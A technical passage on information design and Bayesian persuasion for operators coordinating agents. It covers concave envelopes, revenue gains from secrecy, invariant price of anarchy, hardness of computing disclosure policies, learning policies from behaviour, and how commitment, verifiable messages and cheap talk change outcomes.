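$$\hat v(p)=\max\Big\{\sum_k w_k\,v(\mu_k)\;:\;\sum_k w_k\,\mu_k=p\Big\}.$$

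The function $\hat v$ is the concave envelope of $v$, the lowest concave function that never falls below $v$. It is the string stretched over the graph in the first section. Kamenica and Gentzkow applied the concave envelope to persuasion, but Novikov traces the technique to earlier work by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler on repeated games in which players lack information.

If there are two states, the operator can read the payoff from each policy off the graph at the prior. Secrecy yields the height of the curve, full disclosure yields the height of the straight line between the curve's end points, and the best policy yields the height of the envelope. Some disclosure beats secrecy exactly when the envelope is above the curve. The gain factor over full disclosure is the height of the envelope divided by the height of the line. In the cooperation example, the envelope's height is $p/t$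 and the line's height is $p$.

Mathevet and colleagues generalize the single-agent envelope result to games, where agents' beliefs about each other also matter. For each belief about the state that a public message could create, the operator first finds the most it can achieve with purely private messages. It then takes the concave envelope of the resulting graph, which adds the best public message. The method works for various rules about which equilibrium the agents play, so a cautious operator can assume they play the one that is worst for it.

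If the operator can count on agents to follow its recommendations, it can instead use the linear program described earlier, with revenue or any other aim as the function to maximise.

### Revenue

Nachbar and Xu leave the case of other objectives open. They give auction revenue as an example and write that "tools beyond the price of anarchy may be needed". An example with one buyer shows why. Suppose the buyer's value for an item is 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024, and the probability that it is at least $2^j$ is $2^{-j}$. If the buyer knows the value, each of these prices brings in an average of 1, since doubling the price halves the chance of a sale. The average value is 6, so a buyer who doesn't know the value will pay 6. Secrecy therefore has a gain factor of 6 for revenue. It adds nothing to welfare, because an informed buyer offered a price of 1 always buys. The gain factor for revenue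 grows without limit as more doublings are added.

*Algorithmic Information Disclosure in Optimal Auctions* (Cai, Li and Wu, 2024) studies a seller that can choose both the auction and what each buyer may learn about its own value. The seller does not know the values itself, so it resembles an operator that decides which documents a buyer's agent may inspect but never sees the agent's conclusions. If values are independent, the seller can always earn at least $1-1/e$ of the first-best welfare, or about 63%, by giving each buyer one of two messages and then offering the item to the buyers in turn at fixed prices. A seller without control over information is not guaranteed any fixed share.

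This result implies that the recomputed cap is at most 1.58 times the true gain factor in this setting. Buyers can walk away, so revenue cannot exceed the first-best welfare, and the cap is that welfare divided by the revenue under full disclosure. The seller can earn at least 63% of that welfare, so the true gain factor is at least 63% of the cap.

Their example has two buyers, each of whom values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. The seller can earn at most 1.50 on average if both buyers know their values, and the same if neither does. But the seller can instead inform only the first buyer and offer that buyer the item for 2. If the first buyer refuses, the seller offers it to the second buyer for 1.50, which is what the second buyer expects it to be worth. Average revenue is then 1.75, which equals the first-best welfare, so this policy is the best possible even though it treats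 two identical buyers differently.

The conflict between revenue and openness disappears if the seller can charge for information. The seller could promise full disclosure followed by a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and charge each buyer an entry fee equal to its expected profit. Cai and colleagues note that the seller would then collect the entire surplus.

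Hartline and colleagues derive a price of anarchy for revenue. In a first-price auction with a suitable minimum price for each bidder, equilibrium revenue is at least 1/3.16 of what the best auction would earn, provided that bidders' values are independent and their distributions meet a regularity condition. However, this benchmark is the best auction for bidders that know their own values, and a seller that controls information can earn more. In the example with values up to 1,024, a fixed price is the best way to sell to an informed buyer, so the ratio is 1, yet secrecy raises revenue sixfold. The 3.16 bound therefore limits what a seller could gain from a better auction, but not what it could gain from choosing what to disclose.

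Often the operator cannot change the auction and can only decide what bidders learn. In a second-price auction the best choice depends on the number of bidders. If each value is 1 or 2 as before, and bidders bid what they expect the item to be worth, the average revenue is:

| Bidders | Full disclosure | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.81 | 1.50 |

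With two bidders, secrecy raises revenue by a factor of 1.2 but lowers welfare from 1.75 to 1.50, because the item no longer always goes to the bidder that values it most. *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion* (2026) solves a more general problem, in which each bidder already knows roughly how much it values the item and the seller can sharpen that knowledge. The seller earns most by adding nothing when there are two bidders, and by revealing low values exactly but leaving high ones vague when there are three or more. The vagueness makes the strongest bidders bid alike, so the winner pays close to its own bid.

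The seller's choice of what to disclose is more complicated when bidders can investigate for themselves. *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions Revisited* (2026) lets bidders verify their values at a cost after hearing from the seller, and proves that a revenue-maximising policy still exists. The proof does not guarantee that this policy has a single threshold above which values stay vague, so that simple rule may not apply when an operator's agents can pay for a search.

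### The choice of zero

Even an operator that cares only about welfare has to decide what counts as zero welfare, because adding a constant to the payoffs changes the ratio but not the agents' behaviour, as the data-loading example showed for costs. If the agents' payoffs total 5 under full disclosure and 10 in the first-best, the cap is 2. Adding 90 to both totals lowers the cap to 1.05, while subtracting 5 from both original totals makes it infinite.

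This matters for AI agents because their rewards often have no natural zero. A developer may score the same behaviour from 0 to 1, from −1 to 1 or from 1 to 100, and an agent that maximises its expected score will act the same way on each scale. A price of anarchy calculated from such scores depends partly on the developer's choice of scale.

Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, propose measuring each agent's costs against a reservation cost, the cost at which it would rather not take part. A fixed delay that every traveller must accept then drops out, because it raises the cost and the reservation cost equally. The reservation cost still matters a great deal, as these averages for Pigou's two roads show:

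| What the operator counts | Equilibrium | First-best | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent travelling | 60 | 45 | 1.33 | 15 |
| Minutes saved, if drivers stay at home above 120 | 60 | 75 | 1.25 | 15 |
| Minutes saved, if drivers stay at home above 66 | 6 | 21 | 3.5 | 15 |

The last ratio is high because drivers who would barely bother to travel gain almost nothing from the trip in equilibrium. The ratio measures how much congestion reduces the benefit of travelling, but only if the operator knows when drivers would stay at home.

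### Agents without a common unit

Adding a constant to an agent's payoffs does not change which outcome is first-best, but rescaling one agent's payoffs can. In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, an agent's payoffs are defined only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant, both of which can differ between agents. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, argue that the usual price of anarchy therefore requires payoffs to be comparable between agents, an assumption that the rest of game theory does not need.

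They give a two-player game whose price of anarchy changes from 3/2 to 13/8 when one player's payoffs triple. A prisoner's dilemma reproduces their figures. Both agents get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Both defect in equilibrium, for a total of 4, while the highest possible total is 6. Tripling the first agent's payoffs doesn't change its incentives, so both still defect, but their total becomes 8. The highest possible total is now 13, reached when the first agent defects and the second cooperates. An operator that wanted the highest total would therefore now want the first agent to exploit the second.

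Their alternative multiplies the agents' payoffs instead of adding them. Let $u_i(s^0)$ be agent $i$'s payoff in a baseline outcome, such as receiving nothing, which must be worse for every agent than any outcome under comparison. The operator maximises

$$W(s)=\prod_i\big(u_i(s)-u_i(s^0)\big)^{w_i},$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The invariant price of anarchy is the highest value of $W$ divided by its value in the worst equilibrium. Subtracting the baseline removes any constant, and a change in one agent's unit multiplies the top and bottom of the ratio by the same number. With a baseline of 0 and equal weights, the ratio in the prisoner's dilemma is 3/2 whichever unit the first agent uses. (The plain product, without weights, gives 9/4.)

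They also prove a bound for games in which each agent picks one resource and its payoff falls with the load $x$ no faster than $x^{-d}$. An agent that switched alone to its first-best resource would face at most the equilibrium load plus the first-best load there. Averaged over the agents, that is at most twice the first-best load, so payoffs after such a switch are below first-best payoffs by a factor of at most $2^d$. The invariant price of anarchy is therefore at most $2^d$, even if the agents only satisfy the no-regret condition. When agents that pick the same resource split a fixed prize equally, $d$ is 1 and the bound is 2.

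This measure still requires a choice of baseline. If the baseline in the prisoner's dilemma were one point worse for both agents, the comparison would be between 4 and 3 instead of 3 and 2, and the ratio would fall from 3/2 to 4/3. The product also reflects a different aim from the sum, because an outcome that leaves one agent with almost nothing scores badly even when the others gain a lot. If the agents all earn dollars for the same company, their payoffs share a unit and the operator has no reason to replace the sum with the product.

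The cap on disclosure carries over to this measure if the operator calculates $W$ in each state and then averages. It may fail if the operator first averages each agent's payoff over the states. Suppose that in each of two equally likely states the agents can get 4 each, or one can get 10 and the other 1. The best value of $W$ in either state is 4. But a policy that favours one agent in the first state and the other in the second gives each an average of 5.5, so $W=5.5$. This policy beats the average of the states' best values, which one step of the proof rules out. Shilov and colleagues apply the product to expected payoffs when play is random, and note that the order matters.

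### When an absolute gap is better

In the table for Pigou's roads, the gap was 15 minutes however the operator counted. An absolute gap works better than a ratio when payoffs share a unit but have an arbitrary zero, or when total welfare is close to zero or negative. It is also easier to compare with the cost of designing a disclosure policy. If a better policy would gain at most 5 dollars per task over full disclosure but cost 6 dollars per task to run, the operator should not build it, whatever the ratio. A ratio is more useful when payoffs have a meaningful zero but an arbitrary unit, or when the operator compares tasks of very different sizes.

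Piliouras and colleagues suggest instead comparing what agents get with what each could guarantee for itself. Suppose two agents choose between two identical servers, and each agent's cost is the number of jobs on its server. An agent that picks a server by coin toss has an expected cost of 1.5 whatever the other does. If both agents always use the same server, each has a cost of 2, which is worse than that guarantee. Yet the total of 4 is within the 5/2 bound, because it is twice the first-best total of 2. They also show that averaging over the equilibria that learning agents reach from different starting points does not bound the ratio, since shifting the costs can still make it arbitrarily large.

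An agent also ignores any cost that depends only on what the others do, because it cannot influence that cost. Adding such a cost, for instance the noise one agent's work makes for another, therefore leaves behaviour unchanged but can change both the gap and the first-best outcome. If the noise is real, the operator should count it, even though watching the agents' choices will not reveal it.

Gain factors and gaps can also rank the same policies differently. In the cooperation example with $t=0.05$, the gain factor was 20 for both priors, but the operator gained cooperation in 19 more cases out of 100 with the 1% prior and in 93 more with the 4.9% prior.

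## How hard it is to find a good disclosure policy

An operator that knows the game can find its best private policy by solving a linear program. The program has one variable, $\pi(a\mid\omega)$, for each state $\omega$ and each action profile $a$ (a list with one action per agent). It is the probability that the operator recommends that profile in that state. If the operator gets $V(a,\omega)$ from the profile, whether that is welfare or something else, the program is

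$$\max_{\pi\ge 0}\;\sum_{\omega,\,a}p(\omega)\,\pi(a\mid\omega)\,V(a,\omega)$$

subject to $\sum_a\pi(a\mid\omega)=1$ in every state and to obedience, which adds one linear inequality for every agent, recommendation and alternative action.

*Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) writes out the program for a single agent. With five actions and two states, that program has only ten variables. Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, action profiles, so two states make 19,531,250 variables. There are only 200 obedience constraints (20 per agent), but each contains 3.9 million terms. A powerful solver might still handle that, but not the program for twenty agents, where storing one number per variable would take about 1.5 million gigabytes.

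The difficulty is finding which recommendations to use. The ten agents need at most 202 of the 19.5 million possible recommendations, because a linear program always has an optimal solution with no more non-zero variables than constraints.

Structure in the game can shrink the program enormously. If the agents are interchangeable, so that only the number taking each action matters, the operator needs one variable per state and set of headcounts:

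| Agents | Variables if all agents differ | Variables if agents are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 30 |
| 5 | 6,250 | 252 |
| 10 | 19,531,250 | 2,002 |
| 20 | 190 trillion | 21,252 |

The program also splits into ten small ones if no agent's action affects another's payoff and the operator's objective is a sum with one term per agent. This depends on both conditions and on the messages being private. *Designing Information in a Forest* (2026) studies objectives that are not such a sum, in settings where some agents also see messages meant for others. It proves hardness by encoding max-cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

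### Public messages and the 4/3 barrier

A public policy needs a different method. After a public message, all agents hold the same belief and play an equilibrium of the average game under that belief, so the operator has to choose which beliefs to create from infinitely many. With two states, it can compute the equilibrium cost at 101 beliefs (0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%), then find the lower convex envelope of the graph, which is the highest convex curve that never rises above it. A grid with the same 1% spacing has 4.6 million points with five states and about 4 trillion with ten.

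An operator who wants to maximize welfare can avoid the search by disclosing everything. The agents' total losses are then at most $r$ times what they would be under the best policy, where $r$ is the largest price of anarchy among the states. Computer scientists call a method with such a guarantee an approximation algorithm. Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games*, proved this guarantee for public messages in routing games before Massicot and Langbort's work of 2018. They also proved that in routing games with affine travel times, where $r$ is at most 4/3, guaranteeing a ratio below 4/3 is NP-hard, even if all drivers share an origin and a destination. Unless P equals NP, no fast method that works on every such network has a better guarantee than full disclosure.

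Their proof starts from a planner who may close roads to speed up traffic, as in Braess's paradox. Earlier work showed that it is NP-hard to choose roads that guarantee a delay within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the lowest achievable. Bhaskar and colleagues show that an operator can close roads with messages alone. They place two copies of the planner's network side by side, each with its own entrance. In every state exactly one road is blocked, usually at one of the entrances and occasionally inside a copy. The blockage causes such a long delay that drivers avoid any road that has even a small chance of being blocked.

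The operator then needs two messages. After the first, drivers know that the blockage is at the second copy's entrance, on a road in the first copy that the planner would close, or on a road in the second copy that the planner would keep open. They therefore enter the first copy and stay off the roads that the planner would close. The second message does the same with the copies swapped. Drivers' beliefs must average to the prior, so every road must come under suspicion after at least one message. Having two copies lets the operator cast suspicion on a useful road while everyone is driving in the other copy. Conversely, any good public policy for this game gives a good set of closures (or tolls) for the original network, so a fast method for one problem would solve the other.

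The theorem is about worst-case networks, where the number of states grows with the number of roads. An operator with only two or three states can use the grid. On series-parallel networks where only the fixed part of each travel time is uncertain, full disclosure is already the best public policy. The theorem also does not cover private messages.

### The better of full disclosure and secrecy

Nachbar and Xu rely on Bhaskar and colleagues' theorem for their argument, described earlier, that picking the better of full disclosure and secrecy cannot guarantee better than 4/3 either, unless P equals NP.

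In fact it cannot do so whether or not P equals NP. In the hidden-shortcut game, secrecy about two connecting roads cuts the average trip from 60 minutes to 45. Suppose all trips end at one of two gates. One gate takes no time and the other takes an hour. Each is equally likely to be the fast one, and only the operator knows which it is. The gates have nothing to do with the connecting roads.

| What the operator announces | Average trip in minutes |
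|---|---|
| Gate and connection (full disclosure) | 60 |
| Nothing (secrecy) | 75 |
| Connection only | 90 |
| Gate only | 45 |

The price of anarchy is still 4/3 in every state, and announcing only the gate beats the better of full disclosure and secrecy by exactly that factor. An operator that knows several separate facts should therefore decide whether to disclose each one, rather than only compare disclosing all of them with disclosing none.

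### Which hardness results outlived the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some hardness results for disclosure assume only that P differs from NP, which remains open. Others assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), according to which 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c>0$. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so as to satisfy a list of conditions on up to three variables each. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the theory blog Computational Complexity, that the new algorithm's exponent is of order $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which grows slightly more slowly than $n$.

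Most of the relevant results concern two agents in a zero-sum game, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. The operator sends public messages and wants one particular agent to do well. An operator that cares about welfare has no reason to worry about these games, since the payoffs always add up to zero. *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!* (Rubinstein, 2015) has results in both groups.

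| Operator's problem | What is hard | Assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut travel time in affine routing games | Guaranteeing better than 4/3 | P ≠ NP | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| Favour one agent in a zero-sum game | Coming within a fixed percentage of the best policy | P ≠ NP | Rubinstein |
| The same | Coming within a fixed small amount of it | ETH | Rubinstein |
| The same | Coming within any fixed small amount of it | Planted clique | Bhaskar and colleagues |
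| The same, but the operator may lie about its policy | Coming anywhere near the best policy | P ≠ NP | Rubinstein |
| Get one agent in a zero-sum game to take a particular action | Telling whether the best policy achieves this never or at least half the time | P ≠ NP | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| Find the prior belief at which disclosure achieves most | Coming within a fixed small amount of it | ETH | Bhaskar and colleagues |

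The planted clique assumption is that no fast method can find a moderately large group of mutually linked nodes hidden in a random network. There is no known reduction between it and ETH, so the refutation does not disprove the planted clique assumption.

The row about a particular action shows how finding a good disclosure policy can require solving a hard problem about networks. The state is a random node of a network with $n$ nodes. The agent gets 1 for the action the operator wants, or it can gamble on a link and get $n/(n-2)$ if the link does not touch the state. It can also gamble on nodes, but the other agent's choice deters this. Suppose the operator knows a set of $n/2$ nodes that touches every link, and announces whether the state is in the set. When it is, each link touches the state with probability at least $2/n$, so gambling on a link is worth at most 1 and the agent is willing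 to take the desired action. Finding such a set is NP-hard, and if none exists, no policy ever induces the desired action.

The two rows that rely on ETH have lost their original basis, but as Fortnow points out, the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. Here the conclusions also follow from a weaker assumption, that no algorithm solves 3-SAT problems of size $n$ in time whose exponent is roughly $\sqrt n$. Rubinstein's proof turns such a problem into a game with roughly $2^{\sqrt n}$ strategies, so a fast method for the game would give such an algorithm. For a million variables, ignoring constants, that exponent is about a thousand, while the exponent of the algorithm that refuted ETH is several hundred thousand.

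Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any constant $\varepsilon>0$. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis, which still rules out a fast method for Rubinstein's problem. Only the exact time bound weakens: for games of size $N$, Rubinstein had shown that the running time must be about $N^{\log N}$, which matches the best known algorithm, while the older hypothesis gives $N^{(\log N)^{1-\varepsilon}}$. The result about the best prior survives in the same way.

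The refutation doesn't give operators a faster method either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers already used in practice.

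### Learning a policy from behaviour

All these calculations assume that the operator knows the agents' payoffs and beliefs. If it does not, it can try different policies and watch what the agents do. The usual measure of success is regret, which here means the total payoff the operator loses over $T$ rounds compared with an operator that knew those payoffs and beliefs from the start.

Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, study an operator that does not know one agent's prior belief. Their example is a platform that sells access to a language model and can predict better than the customer whether a request will succeed. The operator estimates the prior by binary search, which also works in the earlier example, where an agent cooperates if it thinks its counterparty is reliable with probability at least 0.5. There, the operator recommends every reliable counterparty and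 a fraction $q$ of the unreliable ones. An agent with prior $p$ follows the recommendation if $q\le p/(1-p)$. If $p$ is 0.3, the agent cooperates at $q=1/3$, which shows that $p$ is at least 0.25. It refuses at $q=0.6$ and again at $q=0.45$, so after three tests the operator knows that $p$ is between 0.25 and about 0.31. Ten tests would narrow the range to a width of 0.0005.

If the agent's threshold is $t$ instead of 0.5, it cooperates up to

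$$q=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-t}{t}.$$

The search finds this cutoff even if the operator knows neither $p$ nor $t$. In this simple case, the operator doesn't need to know whether an agent is hard to persuade because of its beliefs or its payoffs.

A small error in estimating $p$ can ruin the policy. If the operator estimates $p$ at 0.31 and sets $q$ accordingly, an agent with a prior of 0.3 refuses every recommendation, and cooperation drops from the possible 60% to zero. If the operator instead assumes 0.25, the safe end of the range, cooperation is 53%. Li and Lin build a similar safety margin into their algorithm, which handles any number of states and actions.

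An agent that expects to meet the operator again has a reason to mislead it. By refusing at $q=1/3$ it can pass for a sceptic, and the operator will then make its recommendations more reliable. Li and Lin's algorithm records the agent's response but waits a fixed number of rounds before using it. If the agent values later payoffs less than present ones, a long enough delay makes the gain from lying worth less than the immediate loss. They prove that regret grows no faster than $\log^2T$, even compared with an operator that plans its whole sequence of policies in advance. They also prove a lower bound showing that the agent's impatience is necessary. Earlier methods for unknown priors had regret of at least order $\sqrt T$. With natural logarithms and equal constants, $\log^2T$ is smaller than $\sqrt T$ only after about 5,500 rounds, so the advantage may not show in a short deployment.

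In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026), the unknown is an outside source that the agent consults before it acts. Suppose the agent runs a web search that is right about the counterparty 80% of the time. If the operator's message alone would put the agent's belief that the counterparty is reliable below 0.2, the agent refuses to cooperate whatever the search returns. Between 0.2 and 0.8 it follows the search, and above 0.8 it always cooperates. As the belief rises, the agent's rate of cooperation with reliable counterparties climbs in two steps, from 0 to 80% and then to 100%. The operator never sees a search result, but it can infer the search's accuracy from the positions and heights of the steps. The algorithm looks for such steps along a line of beliefs, again by binary search.

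Regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly like $T^{3/4}$, and the bound also contains a factor that depends on the number of states and of possible outside signals. With two of each, equally likely states and equal stakes, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound guarantees something better than losing every round only after 2,048 rounds. With five of each, it takes 49 million rounds. Actual performance could be much better. The method also requires an agent with two actions that responds to each round as if it were the last. The operator must know the agent's payoffs and prior, and how many different signals the outside source can send. The number of test rounds grows only moderately with the size of the problem, but computing the final policy from what the operator has learned takes exponential time.

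Both papers deal with a single agent. With several agents, each one's response also depends on what it thinks the others have heard, so the operator has more to learn and must then still solve the large linear program. Full disclosure requires neither the learning nor the linear program, because an agent's prior and outside sources no longer matter once it knows the state.

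## What changes when agents cannot check the operator's word

Even full disclosure works only if the agents believe what the operator tells them. An agent that doubts the operator may want to check whether a message is true, whether the operator followed the policy it announced, and what the operator told the other agents.

An operator can pass one of these checks and fail another. Take the earlier example, in which an agent cooperates if it thinks its counterparty is reliable with probability at least 0.5, the prior is 0.3, and the operator wants cooperation in every case. Out of 100 counterparties, the operator's best policy recommends cooperating with all 30 reliable ones and 30 of the 70 unreliable ones. If the operator recommends cooperating with all 100, it breaks the policy without making a false statement, because "cooperate" is advice, not a claim about the counterparty. Similarly,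 an agent may know that its own message is true but not know what the other agents were told.

### One example with and without checks

If the agent can rely on the operator to follow its policy, cooperation reaches 60%, the most any policy can achieve when the agent's beliefs must average to its prior.

Suppose instead that the operator cannot commit, but its messages are verifiable. It can prove that a reliable counterparty is reliable, so it always gets cooperation with those. When a counterparty is unreliable, the operator can say so or stay vague. If a vague message ever led to cooperation, the operator would send it for all 70 unreliable counterparties in every 100. At most 30% of the counterparties it described would then be reliable, so the agent would refuse. The agent therefore cooperates 30% of the time, the same as under full disclosure.

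With cheap talk, the operator can send any message in any state, so it sends only the messages most likely to produce cooperation. If that likelihood were above zero, the agent's belief would have to be at least 0.5 after every message. But its beliefs must average to 0.3, so the agent always refuses and cooperation is 0%.

*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2025) gives the same figures of 60% and 0%, and finds that an operator that can commit but may not randomise gets 30%. The agent ranks the regimes differently, because it always makes the right decision with verifiable messages but does so only 70% of the time with either commitment or cheap talk. The agent would therefore gain more here from checking that messages are true than from checking that the operator follows its policy.

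### When true messages are enough

When agents can verify an operator's messages, the operator sometimes ends up revealing everything it knows. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) traces this "unravelling" result to 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Suppose that counterparties have a quality from 1 to 10, and that the agent gives each one business in proportion to the quality it expects. If the operator wants to win each counterparty as much business as possible, it will prove a quality of 10, because any vaguer message would bring in less. A vague message then implies a quality of 9 at most, so the operator will also prove a 9, then an 8, and so on, until the agent takes silence to mean 1.

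The argument depends on the agent responding to every improvement in its beliefs. If the agent can only cooperate or refuse, the operator gains nothing by separating an excellent counterparty from a merely adequate one, so it can be vague. This can even restore the full 60%. Suppose that 100 equally likely counterparties are numbered 1 to 100, and the agent knows that only numbers 1 to 30 are reliable. Only the operator sees which number the agent has met. If the number is 60 or lower, the operator says only that, and the agent cooperates because half of those 60 are reliable. For a higher number that statement would be false, and the agent treats any other statement as bad news. The operator no longer has to randomise, because the counterparty's number replaces the random draw and the agent can check statements about it.

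Titova and Zhang prove when this is possible for one agent with finitely many actions and an operator whose payoff depends only on the agent's action. Verifiable messages do as well as commitment if and only if some best policy meets two conditions:

- It leads to a definite action in each state. If the operator sometimes sent a message with a worse result in the same state, it would always prefer to send the better one.
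- In each state the operator gets at least as much as it would by revealing that state. Otherwise it would reveal it.

With only two states, the best policy in the cooperation example fails the first condition because it recommends an unreliable counterparty with probability 3/7, but with 100 numbered states, a best policy meets both conditions. If the agent has only two actions, some best policy always meets the second condition, and the operator's payoff from verifiable messages gets arbitrarily close to its commitment payoff as each state becomes less likely. An operator that holds a detailed record of every counterparty therefore depends less on commitment than one that knows only "reliable" or "unreliable".

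### Checking only how often each message is sent

Agents often cannot see how the operator assigns messages to states, but they or an outsider can count how often each message is sent. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) calls a policy credible if the operator cannot gain by reassigning messages among the states while keeping each message's overall frequency the same.

Lin and Liu illustrate this with a used-car seller and the same numbers as before. Of 100 cars, 30 are good, and buyers want a car if it is good with probability at least 0.5. If the seller can commit to an inspection policy, it passes 60 cars, 30 good and 30 bad. It gets 2 for each car it sells, and an unsold car is worth 1 if good and 0 if bad, so it earns 120. But without commitment, it could secretly fail the 30 good cars and pass 60 bad ones. Buyers would still see a pass rate of 60%, and the seller would make 120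 from sales and keep 30 good cars, for 150 in total. Buyers who foresee this buy nothing, and the seller keeps all its cars, which are worth 30. Lin and Liu prove that no other informative policy is credible here either.

A school that gets 2 for placing a strong student and 1 for placing a weak one also does best by passing 60 out of 100. But passing a weak student in place of a strong one would lower its payoff by 1, so the policy is credible and the school does as well as if it could commit.

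With more states and actions, the operator could also move messages around in a longer cycle. Let $V(a,\omega)$ be its payoff. A policy is credible if and only if every list of state–action pairs $(\omega_1,a_1),\dots,(\omega_n,a_n)$ that occur under it satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^n V(a_i,\omega_i)\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^n V(a_{i+1},\omega_i),\qquad a_{n+1}=a_1 .$$

The car seller gets 2 + 0 = 2 from selling a good car and keeping a bad one, but 1 + 2 = 3 from keeping the good car and selling the bad one, so the condition fails. For the school, the same comparison is 2 + 0 = 2 against 0 + 1 = 1, so the condition holds.

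An operator that only wants cooperation neither gains nor loses from a swap, so its 60% policy is credible. Lin and Liu show that every policy is credible when the operator's payoff does not depend on the state. But a small difference in commissions can change this. If unreliable counterparties pay the operator slightly more, it is in the car seller's position, and cooperation drops from 60% to zero. If reliable ones pay slightly more, it is in the school's position. Before relying on message counts, agents should find out which cases the operator would rather swap.

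Some policies also require the operator to send messages it will regret. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a credit agency that knows whether a borrower will repay. The lender starts with a 0.5 probability of repayment. It rejects the loan if its probability is below 0.3, gives a small loan from 0.3 up, and gives a huge one if it is certain of repayment. These outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10 to the agency. The agency's best policy is full disclosure, which is worth 5 on average. But when the borrower will not repay, full disclosure gives the agency 0, while disclosing nothing would have given it 1. If the agency can only use policies without such regrets, its best option is to leave the lender with a probability of either 0.3 or 1, which is worth about 3.6 on average.

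The table compares this example with the earlier one.

| What the agent can rely on | Cooperation rate | Credit agency's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Operator follows its policy | 60% | 5 |
| Message frequencies match the policy | 60% | 5 |
| Messages are true | 30% | 5 |
| Nothing | 0% | 1 |

With verifiable messages, the agency keeps its 5 because of unravelling. It proves that good borrowers will repay, and the lender takes silence as a sign that a borrower won't. With cheap talk, every message the agency sends must give it the same payoff. At least one of them leaves the lender's belief at 0.5 or below, so none can yield more than 1.

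### How much commitment is worth

Kamenica and Lin consider one agent with finitely many states and actions. They prove that, apart from coincidences in the payoffs, commitment has no value exactly when some best policy does not randomise. Under such a policy, the agent usually strictly prefers its action after each message, so occasionally sending a message in the wrong state would not change its behaviour. If in some state the operator preferred the action that another message produces, it could improve the policy by occasionally sending that message in that state. A best policy cannot be improved, so the operator never wants to lie. The numbered counterparties are one of the coincidences. The policy there does not randomise, but it leaves the agent exactly indifferent, and cheap talk achieves nothing.

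They also consider cases where both sides' payoffs are drawn at random. As the number of states grows, the share of these cases in which commitment has no value approaches 1/4 with two actions and 1/27 with three. So commitment usually has some value to an operator whose goals are unrelated to the agent's.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) studies a sender that does not know the state. The sender runs tests in private and shows only the results it likes, but it cannot fake them. In the cooperation example, suppose the operator can run ten tests on each counterparty. It chooses a test that reliable counterparties always pass and unreliable ones pass 5.4% of the time, runs it ten times, and shows the agent one pass if there is any. An unreliable counterparty passes at least once with probability 3/7, so a pass leaves the agent with a belief of exactly 0.5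 that the counterparty is reliable, and cooperation is again 60%. If the operator could run only one test, it would choose one that unreliable counterparties pass with probability 3/7. With ten, it needs a stricter test because the agent knows that it sees the best of ten results. The operator has no reason to use an easier test, because the agent assumes the worst about any test it did not expect.

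Arieli and Stewart prove that the commitment payoff remains attainable even if the agent does not know how many tests the operator can run, provided the operator can always run at least one. The agent must also have a response to unexpected evidence that is never better for the operator than the actions its best policy produces. Such a response always exists if the operator's payoff depends only on the agent's action. The noise in the test, like the numbers, replaces the operator's own randomising. This explains how an operator that starts out ignorant can get 60% when one that knows the facts and can only state them gets 30%. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) examines a sender that commits to a public test but cannot promise not to run private ones as well. According to Arieli and Stewart, the commitment payoff sometimes cannot be attained in that model, which uses a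 stricter definition of equilibrium.

All these theorems concern a single receiver, except that Lin and Liu extend their definition to several receivers who get the same public message. Private messages to several agents can change the answer completely. Salcedo (2019), in *Persuading part of an audience*, considers a politician who needs only a majority of the votes and can talk to each voter in private. Suppose, in the same way, that an operator has seven agents and needs only three of them to cooperate with a counterparty. If the counterparty is reliable, it recommends cooperation to all seven. If not, it recommends cooperation to three at random. An agent that hears the recommendation believes that the counterparty is reliable with probability

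$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\times\frac37}=0.5 ,$$

so it cooperates. The operator always gets its three cooperating agents and has nothing to gain by deviating. Cheap talk, which achieved nothing with one agent, here succeeds every time, but only as long as the agents do not talk to each other.

### An operator that wants the agents to do well

If the operator wants to maximise welfare and its policy reaches the first-best in every state when the agents follow it, no other messages could raise welfare further. The operator therefore has no reason to lie, and agents that know its goal have no reason to doubt it. This holds for any number of agents, even if the operator cannot commit to a policy and the agents cannot verify its messages.

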